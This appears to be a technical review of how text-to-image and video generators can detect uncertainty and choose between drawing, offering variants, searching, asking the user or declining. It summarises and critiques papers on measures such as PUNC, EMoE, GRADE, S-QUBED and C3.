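The prompt "my grandmother's kitchen in 1960" could belong to any of the five situations, depending on what the user knows, wants and adds.

| Situation | A user who might send the request |
|---|---|
| Open request | A novelist who wants any kitchen that suits the period |
| One picture in mind | Someone who ate breakfast there as a child and remembers it |
| Reconstruction | Someone with a photograph of one corner who wants to see how the rest really looked |
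| Infeasible request | Someone with a photograph that shows one window, who asks the generator to open the third and change nothing else |
| Unfamiliar concept | Someone who names a make of stove that the model never learned to depict |

The simplest response is to draw a plausible kitchen and add that it is a guess. A novelist will be happy with it, and someone who remembers the room has something to correct. For someone with a photograph of one corner, the note prevents a false belief about the room only while it stays with the picture, and it can get lost when people repost the picture.

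The system also has to detect when it is guessing. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* that image generators have no mechanism for detecting gaps in their knowledge. Without one, developers could still attach the same warning to every picture, but users would probably stop reading it.

**A generator can show several different pictures.** This helps the user who remembers the kitchen, because recognising a floor is easier than describing one. The differences also show the user with the photograph that the rest of the room is uncertain, but not which version is right. If the stove is unfamiliar to the generator, all the pictures may show the wrong one.

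The main drawback of showing several pictures is that the possibilities multiply. Suppose six details of a kitchen are open, such as the floor, the stove and the colour of the walls, and each has four equally likely options. There are then 4⁶ = 4,096 possible kitchens. Four pictures can show every option once, but the chance that one of them gets all six details right is 4 in 4,096, or about 0.1%. The user would have to combine them, asking for the floor from the first and the stove from the third. The generator must also vary the details systematically, because four runs of the same prompt may all return the most common kind of kitchen.

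**A generator can leave part of the picture blank or mark it as invented.** This suits the user with the photograph of one corner. The generator could keep that corner as it is and continue the room in plain outline, so that nobody mistakes the invented part for a record. Even an outline requires the generator to choose a layout, and the result will not look like a photograph. If the user gives only a typed request, almost nothing about the room is settled, and a picture that marked every invented part would be nearly all outline.

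**A generator can look the subject up.** A search can find photographs of the named stove, which solves the problem when the generator doesn't know the concept. It can also show what kitchens of the period looked like in a given country. It cannot find what the user remembers, or this particular kitchen unless someone has published a photograph of it. A period-correct stove may even make an invented room more convincing.

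A generator can **ask the user**, which is the best way to learn what the user remembers. A question such as "Do you have a photograph, or do you remember the room?" would also help the system find out which situation it is in. The novelist will answer that any kitchen will do. The user who wants the third window opened may change the request. Asking doesn't help when the user doesn't know the answer either, and each question delays the picture. Researchers have built agents that choose which questions to ask.

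**Decline.** If that user insists on the third window, the generator should explain the problem and stop. Declining also makes sense when someone would treat a reconstruction as evidence, for instance in a dispute over what the house contained. It would be excessive for a family album, where a labelled guess does little harm. Researchers who train models to decline have to guard against models that decline too readily and deny people pictures they could have made.

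### What searching adds

Wang and colleagues started from 20,840 prompts that people had typed into a commercial image service. The prompts mentioned 31,537 distinct visual subjects, and 93.1% of these appeared in only one prompt. Training on popular subjects would therefore leave many requests uncovered. One of their examples is the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo, for which generators produce a polished but invented design.

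Their test set has 100 prompts that generators handle well unaided and 651 that need outside knowledge. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scores each picture from 0 to 100. The researchers compared drawing without search, searching for every knowledge gap that a separate model identified, and searching selectively. The results for one generator, Qwen-Image-2, were as follows.

| Prompts | No search | Search for every gap | Selective search |
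|---|---|---|---|
| Handled well unaided | 70.7 | 60.4 | 76.5 |
| Helped mainly by reference pictures | 37.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| Helped mainly by written facts | 22.9 | 32.1 | 34.1 |

Always searching improved the pictures when the generator lacked knowledge but made them worse when it didn't. Sometimes a retrieved picture overrode something the generator already drew correctly, and sometimes the generator copied the whole reference, including its background and style. The scores for selective search are probably somewhat inflated, because Gemini 3 Flash compared the pictures made with and without search, kept the better one, and then also did the scoring.

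The researchers also trained a small generator, FLUX.2 Klein 4B, together with a model that decides when to search. The generator first learned from its own better and worse pictures, which let it absorb some of the missing knowledge. The search model then learned from the decisions that had led to better pictures, including decisions not to search. With the trained generator, searching raised the score from 25.0 to 31.8 on prompts that need outside knowledge and from 49.9 to 56.9 on prompts that don't, so it no longer did damage overall. The 31.8 is still far below the 71.0 scored by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, which the researchers say searches the web behind the scenes.

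Son, Oh and colleagues (2025) also reported gains from an earlier system, in *World-to-Image*. They tested it on 100 prompts about memes, recent news and other niche subjects. A language model rated its pictures 86.8 out of 100 for accuracy to the prompt, against 75.5 for the same generator alone. Some of the gain may come from rewriting prompts, which the system also does, rather than from looking things up, since its accuracy also rose by five or six points on two collections of more ordinary prompts.

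Wang and colleagues define the limit of a generator's knowledge by whether searching helps. A piece of knowledge k counts as something the generator can hold internally if

E[Q(picture made with search results for k) − Q(picture made without them)] < ε

where Q is the quality of the picture, ε is a small tolerance, and the average runs over prompts that need k. The layout of the grandmother's kitchen passes this test. The web has nothing on it, so searching brings no improvement. The definition therefore gives the right answer about whether to search, but it would be a poor guide to whether to draw, because it puts facts that the generator knows in the same class as facts that no search can find.

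### Variety and vagueness, or a question first

When the user has the missing fact, a system can resolve the uncertainty before it draws, or it can draw in a way that allows for the uncertainty. Hutchinson and colleagues favor the second option. They suggest that, other things being equal, a picture is better if it is consistent with all the scenes the description allows and no others. By this standard, a picture for "eight tall buildings" should let the viewer count eight but should not add details that the words leave open. They call this approach "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out". The alternative, "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", is to return a set of pictures that covers the possible interpretations.

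The position paper argues that variety will probably be more practical than vagueness, which cannot deal with ambiguous words like "bat". A system can also combine the two, for example by returning a range of faces and some stick figures for "a boss". The paper leaves open how to measure variety in a socially appropriate way and which possibilities to include, and it does not test whether either approach serves users better.

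Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues at Amazon (2022) argue in *Is the Elephant Flying?* that a system should resolve the ambiguity before generating an image. They reject letting the system choose the most sensible reading. The sensible reading of "an elephant and a bird flying" has the elephant on the ground, but a user may want it in the air. Common sense also can't settle the choice when every reading is sensible, as is sometimes the case.

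The published version of *Resolving Ambiguities in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) presents the Text-to-image Ambiguity Benchmark, a set of 1,200 ambiguous prompts with 4,690 possible readings. Some are grammatically ambiguous, such as "The girl looks at the bird and the butterfly; it is green". Others, such as "an image of a doctor", leave open a person's sex, age or skin colour. Given six worked examples, a small language model either asked the user a question ("Is the bird green?") or listed possible scenes to choose from. The system added the user's reply to the prompt and passed it to one of two early generators, OpenAI's DALL-E or the openly available DALL-E Mega.

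The researchers checked each image by asking a second model a yes-or-no question based on the intended reading. Clarification raised the share of images that matched the user's intention by over 11% on average, across more than 15,000 images. Human raters judged 400 of the images and broadly agreed with the automatic check. But clarification made results worse for some prompts whose ambiguity lay in a prepositional phrase, such as "The girl approaches the shelf with a green plate". The researchers attribute this to the generators, which struggled with prepositions even when the meaning was clear. Those generators are now several years old, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current ones.

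The benchmark's prompts have about four readings each on average, so a generator that drew each reading correctly could cover a typical prompt with four pictures, and the user could choose one instead of answering a question. The kitchen has thousands of possible combinations, so a few questions would narrow them down much faster, provided the user remembers the room.

Asking the user works less well when the prompt is about people. Mehrabi and colleagues show that generators produce more varied florists when users specify the florist's sex or skin colour. But a user who does not care may skip the question, and the generator then produces its usual florist. The varied sets that Hutchinson and colleagues propose do not depend on whether the user cares.

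The experiment also favoured asking. Whoever answered the questions worked from an assigned interpretation of the prompt, so they always had a right answer to give, and the scores did not penalise interrupting the user. Every prompt in the benchmark was ambiguous, so the system never had to decide whether a question was needed. Mehrabi and colleagues leave detecting ambiguity to future work.

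## Measuring uncertainty in text-to-image models

A system needs some sign of which prompts are difficult to choose between drawing, asking, searching and declining. In machine learning that sign is usually an uncertainty score, which should be high for inputs that need special treatment and low for the rest, but image generators have no built-in score of this kind.

### Why a picture comes without a confidence score

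An image classifier gives a probability to each possible label for what a photograph shows. If the highest probability is 99%, that label is probably right. If it is 40%, a program can set the photograph aside for a person to check.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise and never computes the probability of the image it produces. Some autoregressive generators do, because they assign a probability to each fragment of the image in turn. But Franchi and colleagues point out that this probability carries little information about what the image shows. Changing the contrast or brightness can alter the probability greatly without changing the content.

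Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how much two pictures differ in meaning. Swapping a zebra's black and white stripes changes nearly every pixel on the animal, yet it is still a zebra. When a traffic light turns from red to green, few pixels change, but the difference matters to drivers. Franchi and colleagues therefore argue that uncertainty should concern meaning. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) partly addresses this by passing pictures through a network such as CLIP, which has learned to match pictures with captions, and measuring the spread of the resulting features instead of the pixels.

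### Comparing pictures with pictures

The most direct test is to run a prompt twice and see whether the two pictures match. Franchi and colleagues use it as a baseline, along with two methods that other researchers designed to detect unusual photographs. One adds noise to a generated picture, has the model remove it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. The other masks parts of the picture and has the model fill them in again. All three compare images either pixel by pixel or with LPIPS, a learned measure of how similar two pictures look. They also require extra computation, and the noise method with its original settings needs about 50 times as much as generating a single picture.

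Researchers test such a method on a mix of ordinary prompts and prompts that should cause uncertainty. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random prompt of the second kind gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ordinary one. An AUROC of 100% is perfect, 50% is no better than chance, and anything lower means that ordinary prompts tend to get the higher uncertainty scores.

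### PUNC: describing the picture in words

Franchi and colleagues' own method, PUNC (Prompt-based UNCertainty estimation), compares text instead of images. The generator draws one picture from the prompt. A vision-language model, which reads images and writes text, then describes the picture, and a standard formula compares this description with the prompt.

The comparison gives two numbers, recall and precision. Recall is the share of the prompt that comes back in the caption. A concept the generator has not learned will be missing from the picture and therefore from the caption, so low recall stands for epistemic uncertainty. Precision is the share of the caption that was already in the prompt. If the prompt leaves much open, the generator has to add details that then appear in the caption, so low precision stands for aleatoric uncertainty.

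Suppose the prompt is "a red fox asleep on a mossy log", and the caption reads "a red fox lies on a log in a snowy forest at dusk". Six of the prompt's eight words return (a, red, fox, on, a, log), and the caption has 13 words, so

recall = 6/8 = 75%

precision = 6/13 ≈ 46%

The missing "mossy" may mean that the generator failed to draw moss. The prompt did not specify the snow, the forest or the dusk. The word "asleep" is missing because the captioner wrote "lies", although the fox may well be asleep. This word count is called ROUGE-1. A variant, ROUGE-L, counts the words in the longest sequence that appears in both texts in the same order, which is also six here. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so "lies" would earn partial credit for "asleep".

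For ordinary prompts, the researchers used 20,000 detailed GPT-4 descriptions of ImageNet photographs. For unfamiliar ones, they had another model caption satellite images, microscope images and close-ups of textures, which are rare in the web data used to train many generators. For vague ones, they used 2,000 prompts made up of "An image of" or a similar phrase followed by the name of an ImageNet category. They tested all the prompts on four openly available generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, PixArt-Σ and SDXS.

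The table gives the average AUROC. The PUNC column uses ROUGE-L, with recall for the unfamiliar subjects and precision for the vague prompts. The other columns show whichever distance measure did better. The noise and masking methods have no results for SDXS, which generates an image in a single step, so their averages cover three generators.

| Prompts | PUNC | Two pictures | Noise and restore | Mask and refill |
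|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 90.75% | 46.58% | 66.29% | 56.17% |
| Remote sensing | 89.04% | 40.63% | 82.59% | 85.39% |
| Texture | 57.01% | 52.37% | 72.64% | 69.68% |
| Vague | 100.00% | 58.74% | 42.88% | 42.55% |

PUNC does best on three of the four sets but clearly loses on textures. Its texture average combines a score of 84.10% with PixArt-Σ and scores close to chance with the other three generators. Franchi and colleagues suspect that some generators' training data included textures, in which case those prompts did not test unfamiliar inputs.

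Even at 90.75%, a working system would make many mistakes. Suppose it declines whenever the score passes a threshold, and the threshold lets 95% of ordinary prompts through. It would then decline 5% of the requests it could have fulfilled (its false refusal rate), while about 41% of the microscopy prompts would still get through.

The results also depend heavily on the captioner. The figures in the table come from Molmo, an openly available vision-language model. With captions from Llama 3.2 Vision, the microscopy score drops to 47.01%, and with captions from LLaVA-NeXT it is 68.95%. The wording of the prompts may be part of the reason. LLaVA-NeXT also wrote the prompts for the unfamiliar subjects, and some of them contain phrases such as "The image you've provided appears to be". Molmo's captions tend to open with "The photo shows" and Llama's with "The image", so Llama's captions share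 more words with these prompts, whatever is in the picture. Some of what PUNC measures may therefore be differences in writing style.

A captioner also cannot confirm that an image shows a subject it does not recognise. Franchi and colleagues showed Molmo real photographs of politicians and asked whether a named person was in them. It recognised Kishida Fumio, their example of a face that a generator might not have learned, in only 33% of his photographs. A caption such as "a man in a dark suit" would omit his name whether or not the generated portrait looked like him.

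### Vagueness or length

PUNC's perfect score on vague prompts may have little to do with vagueness. Word precision cannot exceed the number of words in the prompt divided by the number in the caption. "An image of teapot" has four words, and many of Molmo's captions have 60 or more, so precision for those captions is at most about 7%, whatever the picture shows. Common words like "a", "the" and "with" would probably be enough to give a detailed 60-word prompt a higher precision than that. PUNC would probably separate vague prompts from detailed ones almost as well if the pictures were shuffled.

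BERTScore, which compares meanings, has an AUROC of only 58.96% on the vague prompts with Molmo's captions. This suggests that the signal mostly disappears once exact words stop counting, but the figure may not be Molmo's. The appendix lists identical BERTScore results for Molmo's and Llama's captions, to the hundredth of a percent, for every generator and for all the vague, adversarial and misspelled prompts. Two captioners are unlikely to agree that closely, so one set of results was probably copied by mistake. With LLaVA-NeXT's captions, BERTScore reaches 99.01%.

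That higher figure does not support the claim either, because a short prompt also lowers BERTScore precision. The metric matches each word of the caption with the closest word in the prompt and averages the similarities. A four-word prompt contains few words to match, so most caption words get a poor match.

Neither explanation accounts for the results on another of the study's prompt sets. The researchers made a version of the ordinary prompts with spelling and grammar mistakes, then deleted half the words at random. The deletion makes the prompts both shorter and vaguer, so it should have raised the AUROC whichever of the two PUNC detects. With ROUGE-L, the AUROC only went from 34.07% to 34.12%. Both figures are also below 50%, which means the damaged prompts generally scored as less uncertain than the intact ones.

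Franchi and colleagues' ordinary prompts are all detailed and their vague ones all short, so their comparison cannot show whether PUNC distinguishes vagueness from brevity. A fairer test would vary length and vagueness separately. Some of the two-word prompts in *Draw and Tell* could supply the short prompts for this test. "Times Square" names one place, whereas "artificial intelligence" has no fixed appearance, so the generator has to choose one. A measure of vagueness should score "artificial intelligence" well above "Times Square", and it should also flag a long prompt that describes a mood in detail but never names a subject.

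Even a perfect vagueness score would not be enough to decide when to ask the user a question, since "a dog" and "my dog" would score much the same. The added words may be more useful than the score. A list such as "snowy, forest, dusk" shows which choices the generator made on its own, and an assistant could pick the one most worth asking about.

### Disagreement between experts

PUNC can estimate uncertainty only after the picture is finished, while *EMoE* (Berry, Brando and colleagues, 2025) does so after the first of 25 denoising steps. EMoE requires a mixture-of-experts model, which has several versions of some layers, called experts, and a router that selects and blends a few of them for each input. The model used in the paper combines four publicly available image models, including one for photorealistic pictures and one for anime.

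In normal use, the model blends the experts' outputs at every such layer. EMoE keeps them apart at the first one, which creates four paths through the network. All four start from the same prompt and the same noise. Halfway through the network, each path yields 1,280 × 8 × 8 = 81,920 numbers, and the uncertainty for a prompt y is

EU(y) = (1/D) Σ_d Var_i(m_{i,d})

Here m_{i,d} is the d-th number on path i, and D is 81,920. Each number has a variance across the four paths, and the score is the average of these variances. For example, a number's variance is 0 if the paths give 3, 3, 3 and 3, and 4 if they give 1, 5, 1 and 5.

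Without the shared noise, the score would mix the experts' disagreement with the ordinary variation between runs. EMoE is therefore meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, and there is no particular reason to expect its score to rise when a user types "my dog".

Berry and colleagues sorted 40,000 English captions of everyday photographs into four equal groups by this score, then used the CLIP score to measure how well the generated pictures matched the captions. The CLIP score fell steadily from 31.58 in the least uncertain group to 31.22 in the most uncertain. The trend is statistically clear but very small. By these figures, a system that declined the most uncertain quarter of requests would raise its average only from 31.44 to 31.51, which is little improvement for 10,000 refusals.

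EMoE does better on prompts the model handles very poorly. The researchers translated 10,000 of the captions into Finnish, and the CLIP score fell to 16.41. EMoE distinguished Finnish prompts from English ones with an AUROC of 73.9%. The router's uncertainty about which experts to use achieved only 54.3%, so this uncertainty can be low even when the chosen experts' outputs differ.

A program that identifies languages would do this job better, but the uncertainty score also responds to single words. "Pizza" is the same word in Finnish and English, and 46.67% of the Finnish prompts that contained it fell into the least uncertain quarter, compared with 21.54% of the English ones. Across 25 languages, average uncertainty and average CLIP score had a correlation of −0.79.

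The Finnish prompts also show why users need such a signal. They produced attractive pictures that were mostly unrelated to the request. On an automatic rating of visual appeal, which ignores the prompt, these pictures scored 5.92 out of 10, slightly more than the 5.74 for pictures from the English prompts.

EMoE takes little extra computation, raising the time for one picture from 3.58 to 4.5 seconds. But it requires access to the model's internal values and a set of experts that differ enough to produce different results, so outsiders cannot apply it to a commercial service that returns only pictures. They could use PUNC, which needs only the prompt and the picture.

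### Reading a generator while it draws

Newer work extracts more specific information than a single score from the generator's internal activations. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about a picture that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had only begun to draw. They trained it on the generator's activations and about 2.5 million questions and answers. Many of the questions concern details that the prompt leaves open. For the prompt "capital letter a", for instance, one can ask what colour the letter will be and get the answer "dark green".

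By step 6 of 28, the reader could often answer correctly even when the partly generated image was still blurry. A vision-language model that looked at the same blurry image did much worse. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly easy to read by then, while accuracy for colours, textures, clothing and hair improved considerably in later steps.

Yamamoto and colleagues built this reader to understand and steer generators, and their experiments on reading activations measure whether its answers match the final picture. An answer of "dark green" does not show whether anything made the generator more likely to produce green than another color. The reader could still support abstention much as PUNC's added words could, but earlier, by listing the choices the prompt did not dictate while most of the picture is still to be generated and there is time to ask the user about them.

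Generators that write a plan before they draw offer another signal of uncertainty, because a language model assigns a probability to every word it writes. *From Broad Exploration to Stable Synthesis* (2026) measured the entropy of these plans, which is high when the model gives many possible next words similar probabilities. Plans with higher entropy tended to lead to pictures with lower reward scores. The comparison covered only cases where the image stage behaved consistently, and a low reward can have many causes besides a missing fact.

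Wang and colleagues found that flagging prompts with proper names, though simpler than these methods, is a poor way to find gaps in Qwen-Image's knowledge. The model handled many prompts with proper nouns well unaided, and some of those with the largest gaps contained hardly any names.

### When agreement misleads

Comparing several samples remains the easiest check to build, since it works with any generator, but it did worse in the PUNC study than the table suggests. When Franchi and colleagues measured similarity with LPIPS, the two-picture test scored 23.90% on microscopy, 32.11% on textures and 40.63% on remote sensing. All three scores are below 50%, so two pictures for an unfamiliar prompt tended to resemble each other more than two pictures for an ordinary one. The subjects may explain part of this, as two patches of gravel look more alike than two street scenes. Still, a system that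 abstained whenever its samples differed would have abstained mostly on ordinary prompts.

Samples can also agree because the generator always fills a gap in the same way. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens in 12 models. For each of 100 everyday concepts, a language model wrote six prompts that left details open, three with familiar settings and three with odd ones, such as "a cookie in a volcano crater". Each generator drew 100 pictures per prompt. GPT-4o then answered questions about the pictures, such as what shape the cookie was. Its answers matched those of the majority of human raters in about 90% of the cases the raters checked.

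In one case, 98% of the cookies were round. Four independent runs would then all produce round cookies about 92% of the time (0.98⁴), so the shape would nearly always pass a consistency check as settled. Rassin and colleagues define a default behaviour as one answer accounting for at least 80% of the pictures. They found this for 39% to 56% of concept-attribute combinations, depending on the model.

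A generator whose samples agree may still be able to draw something else. *DIMCIM* (2025) describes a model that drew refrigerators in few colours when the prompt named none, but produced other colours on request. Rassin and colleagues trace such defaults to captions. People rarely write "yellow banana", so the pictures captioned "banana" are nearly all yellow. When the team prompted three versions of Stable Diffusion with captions from the models' training data, the mix of shapes and colours in the output closely followed the mix in the original photographs.

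Whether this is a fault depends on the request. A round cookie is a sensible default, because someone who wants a star-shaped one will usually say so. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives a more serious example, a generator that imposes one culture's custom by drawing a tall, white, tiered cake for every wedding cake request. If the request is for "my dog", a generator that always draws a golden retriever will be wrong for most owners. Gemini's repeated unmaskings of one senator were also consistent but inaccurate.

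Agreement among a model's pictures may also become less informative as generators improve. Rassin and colleagues score diversity from 0, when every picture is the same in the respect being measured, to 1, when all the options are equally common. The early Stable Diffusion 1.1 scored 0.64, while the larger and more recent FLUX.1-dev scored 0.47. Models that left out the requested object less often also produced more uniform pictures. The researchers draw no causal conclusion, because they tested only 12 models, which differ in many ways. But if the pattern holds, a check based on agreement would report higher confidence for better models even when they have no more information about what the user wants.

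Varying the input between samples improves the measurement somewhat. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images and finds that repeated sampling understates their uncertainty when the model's internal representation of the image is itself overconfident. It therefore alters the image slightly for each sample. The equivalent for a generator is to reword the prompt. In Rassin and colleagues' data, the share of default behaviours was 49% to 70% within single prompts and 39% to 56% when they pooled all six prompts. Many defaults therefore persisted when the prompt changed.

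A single number for the amount of variation among samples cannot distinguish two competing readings from one dominant reading and an outlier, as Roy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Uncertainty Quantification in Modern Art*, a study of generated video. Two competing readings, such as the two kinds of bat, are a good reason to ask the user a question, while an outlier may just be a bad picture.

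Midjourney, a commercial service, can also produce similar pictures for unrelated prompts. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025) gave it 130 prompts that it was unlikely to recognise, including invented names, misspelled words, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. The same few motifs recurred, including a woman with a bird on her head instead of a hat. The prompt "pagpag", the Tagalog name for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, can produce a painting of a woman whose face is hidden by a cloud.

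The researchers used a constant seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. With other seeds, the same prompt produced different stock pictures that shared only some motifs. Someone who ran "pagpag" several times might therefore mistake this variety for a range of interpretations. Comparing different prompts on the same seed could reveal more. If a prompt and a string of nonsense yield nearly the same picture, the prompt has contributed almost nothing.

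Simonen and colleagues suggest that interfaces indicate which parts of a prompt the generator could interpret. That would warn the person who typed "pagpag", but it would not help the owner who typed "my dog", because the generator recognizes both words.

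## Measuring uncertainty in generated video

A video has to show everything a still picture shows and also what happens next. A photograph of a cup at the edge of a table leaves open whether the cup will fall, and the prompt "a cat doing something" leaves open nearly everything that happens. In either case, a video generator has to pick one sequence of events.

Errors can also build up over the length of a clip. Many systems produce a long clip in short chunks, each continuing from the frames before it. If a robot's gripper comes out slightly bent in one chunk, the next chunk starts from a bent gripper. If each chunk has a 95% chance of adding no serious error, the chance that a 12-chunk clip contains none is 0.95¹² ≈ 54%. A single score for the whole clip would not show where it went wrong.

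Running the prompt again, the simplest check on a still picture, takes a lot of computation for video. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that video models cannot put their confidence into words, so methods that question a chatbot about its own answers do not work for them. A group at Princeton University has published two alternatives. S-QUBED generates many videos from the same prompt and measures how much they differ, while C3 trains a small extra network to estimate the uncertainty in each part of a single video.

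### S-QUBED: a hundred videos for one request

Many video products use a language model to expand a short prompt before passing it to the video model. "A cat doing something" might become a description of a cat that licks its paws, turns to the camera and meows. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, build their method on this step. They treat the detailed prompt z as a latent (hidden) variable between the user's prompt ℓ and the video v:

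p(v | ℓ) = ∫ p(v | z) p(z | ℓ) dz

S-QUBED then works as follows:

1. A language model writes ten detailed prompts that all fit the user's prompt.
2. An embedding model turns each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The spread of the ten lists is the aleatoric uncertainty, h(Z | ℓ).
3. The video model makes ten videos from each detailed prompt, 100 in all. The average spread within each group of ten is the epistemic uncertainty, h(V | Z).
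4. The sum of the two is the total uncertainty.

S-QUBED measures spread by fitting a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve wrapped around a sphere, and calculating its entropy. The entropy is lower when the points cluster more tightly.

For "a cat napping", all ten detailed prompts describe sleeping cats, so the aleatoric part is small. To illustrate the epistemic part, Mei and colleagues imagine a model trained only on videos of cats and dogs. Asked for a roaring lion, it might show a large cat meowing in a park in one run and a cat barking in a forest in the next.

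The two parts do not match their labels exactly. Even a detailed prompt leaves something out, such as the colour of the cat, so a perfectly informed model would still produce varied videos. S-QUBED would count that variety as missing knowledge. A model can also be consistently wrong, as with still pictures. In the paper's opening example, the prompt asks for "Jeff Einstein" walking on a beach and the video shows Albert Einstein. If every run made this mistake, the epistemic score would be low.

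The formula for the total, h(V | ℓ) = h(V | Z) + h(Z | ℓ), is also wrong, because the right-hand side is the entropy of the video and the detailed prompt together, not of the video alone. Suppose there are two equally likely detailed prompts, one about a cat thinking of fish and one about a cat thinking of mice, and both lead to the same video. The video is certain, but the formula still adds one bit of uncertainty for the choice of prompt. The total can therefore be too high when the detailed prompts differ in ways that do not affect the video.

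The aleatoric part may be the more practical one for abstention. It needs only ten short texts, so a product could calculate it before generating any video, while it can still ask the user a question.

### Testing the ranking

The usual test of calibration checks how often a model is right when its stated confidence is, say, 80%. Generated videos are rarely simply right or wrong, so Mei and colleagues test whether more uncertain requests lead to less accurate videos. They use Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of requests:

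τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

If the more uncertain request in each pair always had the less accurate videos, τ would be −1. Ranking requests correctly in this way is a weaker property than calibration. Multiplying every uncertainty score by ten leaves τ unchanged, so even a τ of −1 would not show at what score a system should abstain.

The requests were captions of real clips from Panda-70M and VidGen-1M. Panda-70M's captions range from vague to very specific, while VidGen-1M's are mostly detailed. The researchers tested one model, NVIDIA's openly available Cosmos-Predict2, which first makes an image from the prompt and then animates it. They also considered Google's Veo 3, but it was limited to 5 to 20 videos a month, and S-QUBED needs 100 videos per request. They released a dataset of about 40,000 generated videos, enough for about 400 requests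 at that rate.

Each request's accuracy was the average CLIP similarity between its generated videos and the clip its caption came from. The table shows the confidence level at which uncertainty and accuracy were negatively correlated. The researchers tested each part of the uncertainty separately, using requests for which the other part was close to zero.

| Uncertainty | Panda-70M | VidGen-1M |
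|---|---|---|
| Total | 99% | 89.9% |
| Aleatoric | 94.5% | 92.3% |
| Epistemic | 98.3% | 91.7% |

Mei and colleagues treat all six results as evidence of calibration, but only two, both on Panda-70M, meet the common standard of 95%. These levels also measure how unlikely the correlation would be by chance, not how strong it is.

### When many videos would be correct

The test scores a video's accuracy by how close it is to a single original clip, which the model had no way of knowing. For the prompt "a cat doing something", a video of a cat chasing a ball gets a low score if the original clip shows a cat asleep, even though the video fully satisfies the prompt.

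Comparing generated videos with the original clips undermines the aleatoric result most. The vaguer a caption is, the harder it is to guess the clip behind it, so similarity should fall as vagueness rises, regardless of video quality. The choice of measure strengthens this effect. The researchers ranked ten Panda-70M prompts by vagueness and compared four measures of accuracy. They chose CLIP similarity because it was the only one with a significant negative correlation with that ranking. A score that detects vagueness was therefore likely to do well when evaluated against CLIP similarity.

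The epistemic result is more informative because fewer videos fit a detailed caption, which makes the original clip a fairer standard. In one example, the prompt mentioned the "Behind the Gloves" logo, which the model had not learned.

The test therefore suits a request like "my dog" better than one like "a dog".

Disagreement between videos can be a poor guide to accuracy, even when there is a hidden target to compare them with. Roy and colleagues generated four videos from each of 250 captions of modern artworks without showing the model the artworks. They sorted the captions into high and low uncertainty by how much the videos differed, and checked whether each set came close to the original. The sets came close for 97 of the 153 high-uncertainty captions (63%) and 60 of the 97 low-uncertainty captions (62%). Panda-70M may have given a clearer result because its captions vary more in how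 much they specify.

### Disagreement as a sign of unfamiliar input

Disagreement between videos works better for detecting input unlike anything in the training data. Pallotta, Raoufi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Uncertainty as a Self-supervised Signal for Semantic Similarity Learning*, further trained Cosmos-Predict2 on driving footage. They gave it first frames from driving scenes, underwater footage, surgery, skin photographs and paintings. They generated two videos from each frame and compared them using V-JEPA 2.1, a network that turns videos into lists of features. The AUROC averaged 71.75% over the four unfamiliar collections.

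The two-video test's score rose to 81.73% when the researchers kept only about a third of the features. To choose them, they generated several videos for each of 200 other prompts, half everyday and half specialised, and looked for features that stayed stable for the everyday prompts but varied for the specialised ones. A video version of the noise-and-restore test scored higher, at 89.65%. With another feature network, VideoMAEv2, the two-video test reached only 70.45% even after selection, so the score depends heavily on how one compares the videos. Telling a road from a skin lesion is also easy, and a simple image classifier could probably do it without generating any video.

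Variation between samples may be a less reliable measure of uncertainty in faster generators. Developers often train a model to produce video in a few steps instead of dozens, and *Uncertainty DMD* (2026) reports that one common way of doing this makes the samples less varied, which it calls "uncertainty collapse". Two videos from such a model may agree because of the speed-up rather than because uncertainty is lower.

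Models that build video from a sequence of tokens provide probabilities for those tokens, but these can be a misleading measure of uncertainty. *Entropy-Guided k-Guard Sampling for Long-Horizon Autoregressive Video Generation* (2026) finds high entropy in repeating textures such as sky, foliage and road, where many tokens would look equally plausible. Entropy can also collapse during long generations as texture disappears, so the model looks more certain while the picture gets worse.

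### C3: a confidence for every small patch

C3 applies to world models, which in robotics are video models that predict what a robot's camera will record if the robot makes a given series of movements. Engineers can use them to test a control program without risking a real robot. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) wanted a confidence estimate for each part of each frame, because a robot acts on details such as whether its gripper is holding a pot.

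The video model works in latent space, a compressed version of the video, and C3 adds a small network there, called a probe. The probe reads the model's internal features from its second-to-last layer, along with the robot's movements. For each number in the compressed video it outputs a probability q that the number is accurate. "Accurate" means that the generated value x̂ is close enough to the value x* from a real recording of the same movements:

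|x̂ − x*| ≤ ε

One version of C3 fixes the error threshold ε in advance, another sorts errors into ranges, and the most flexible one lets the user choose ε afterwards. C3 trains its probe on recorded robot footage, with y = 1 where the generated video was accurate and y = 0 where it was not. One of the training penalties is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the probe's estimated probability that the video is accurate.

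This penalty is lowest on average when the probe's stated probability matches the actual accuracy rate. If patches of a certain kind are accurate 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.3 for an answer of 100%, 0.25 for 50%, and 0.21 for 70%, which is the minimum. Training the probe does not change the video model, so C3 measures errors without correcting them.

To test calibration, Mei and colleagues sorted the predictions into 20 bins by confidence. In each bin they compared the average confidence with the share of predictions that were accurate. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap. On 83 test recordings from DROID, a varied collection of robot footage, the expected calibration error was 7.3 percentage points and the maximum was 17.4.

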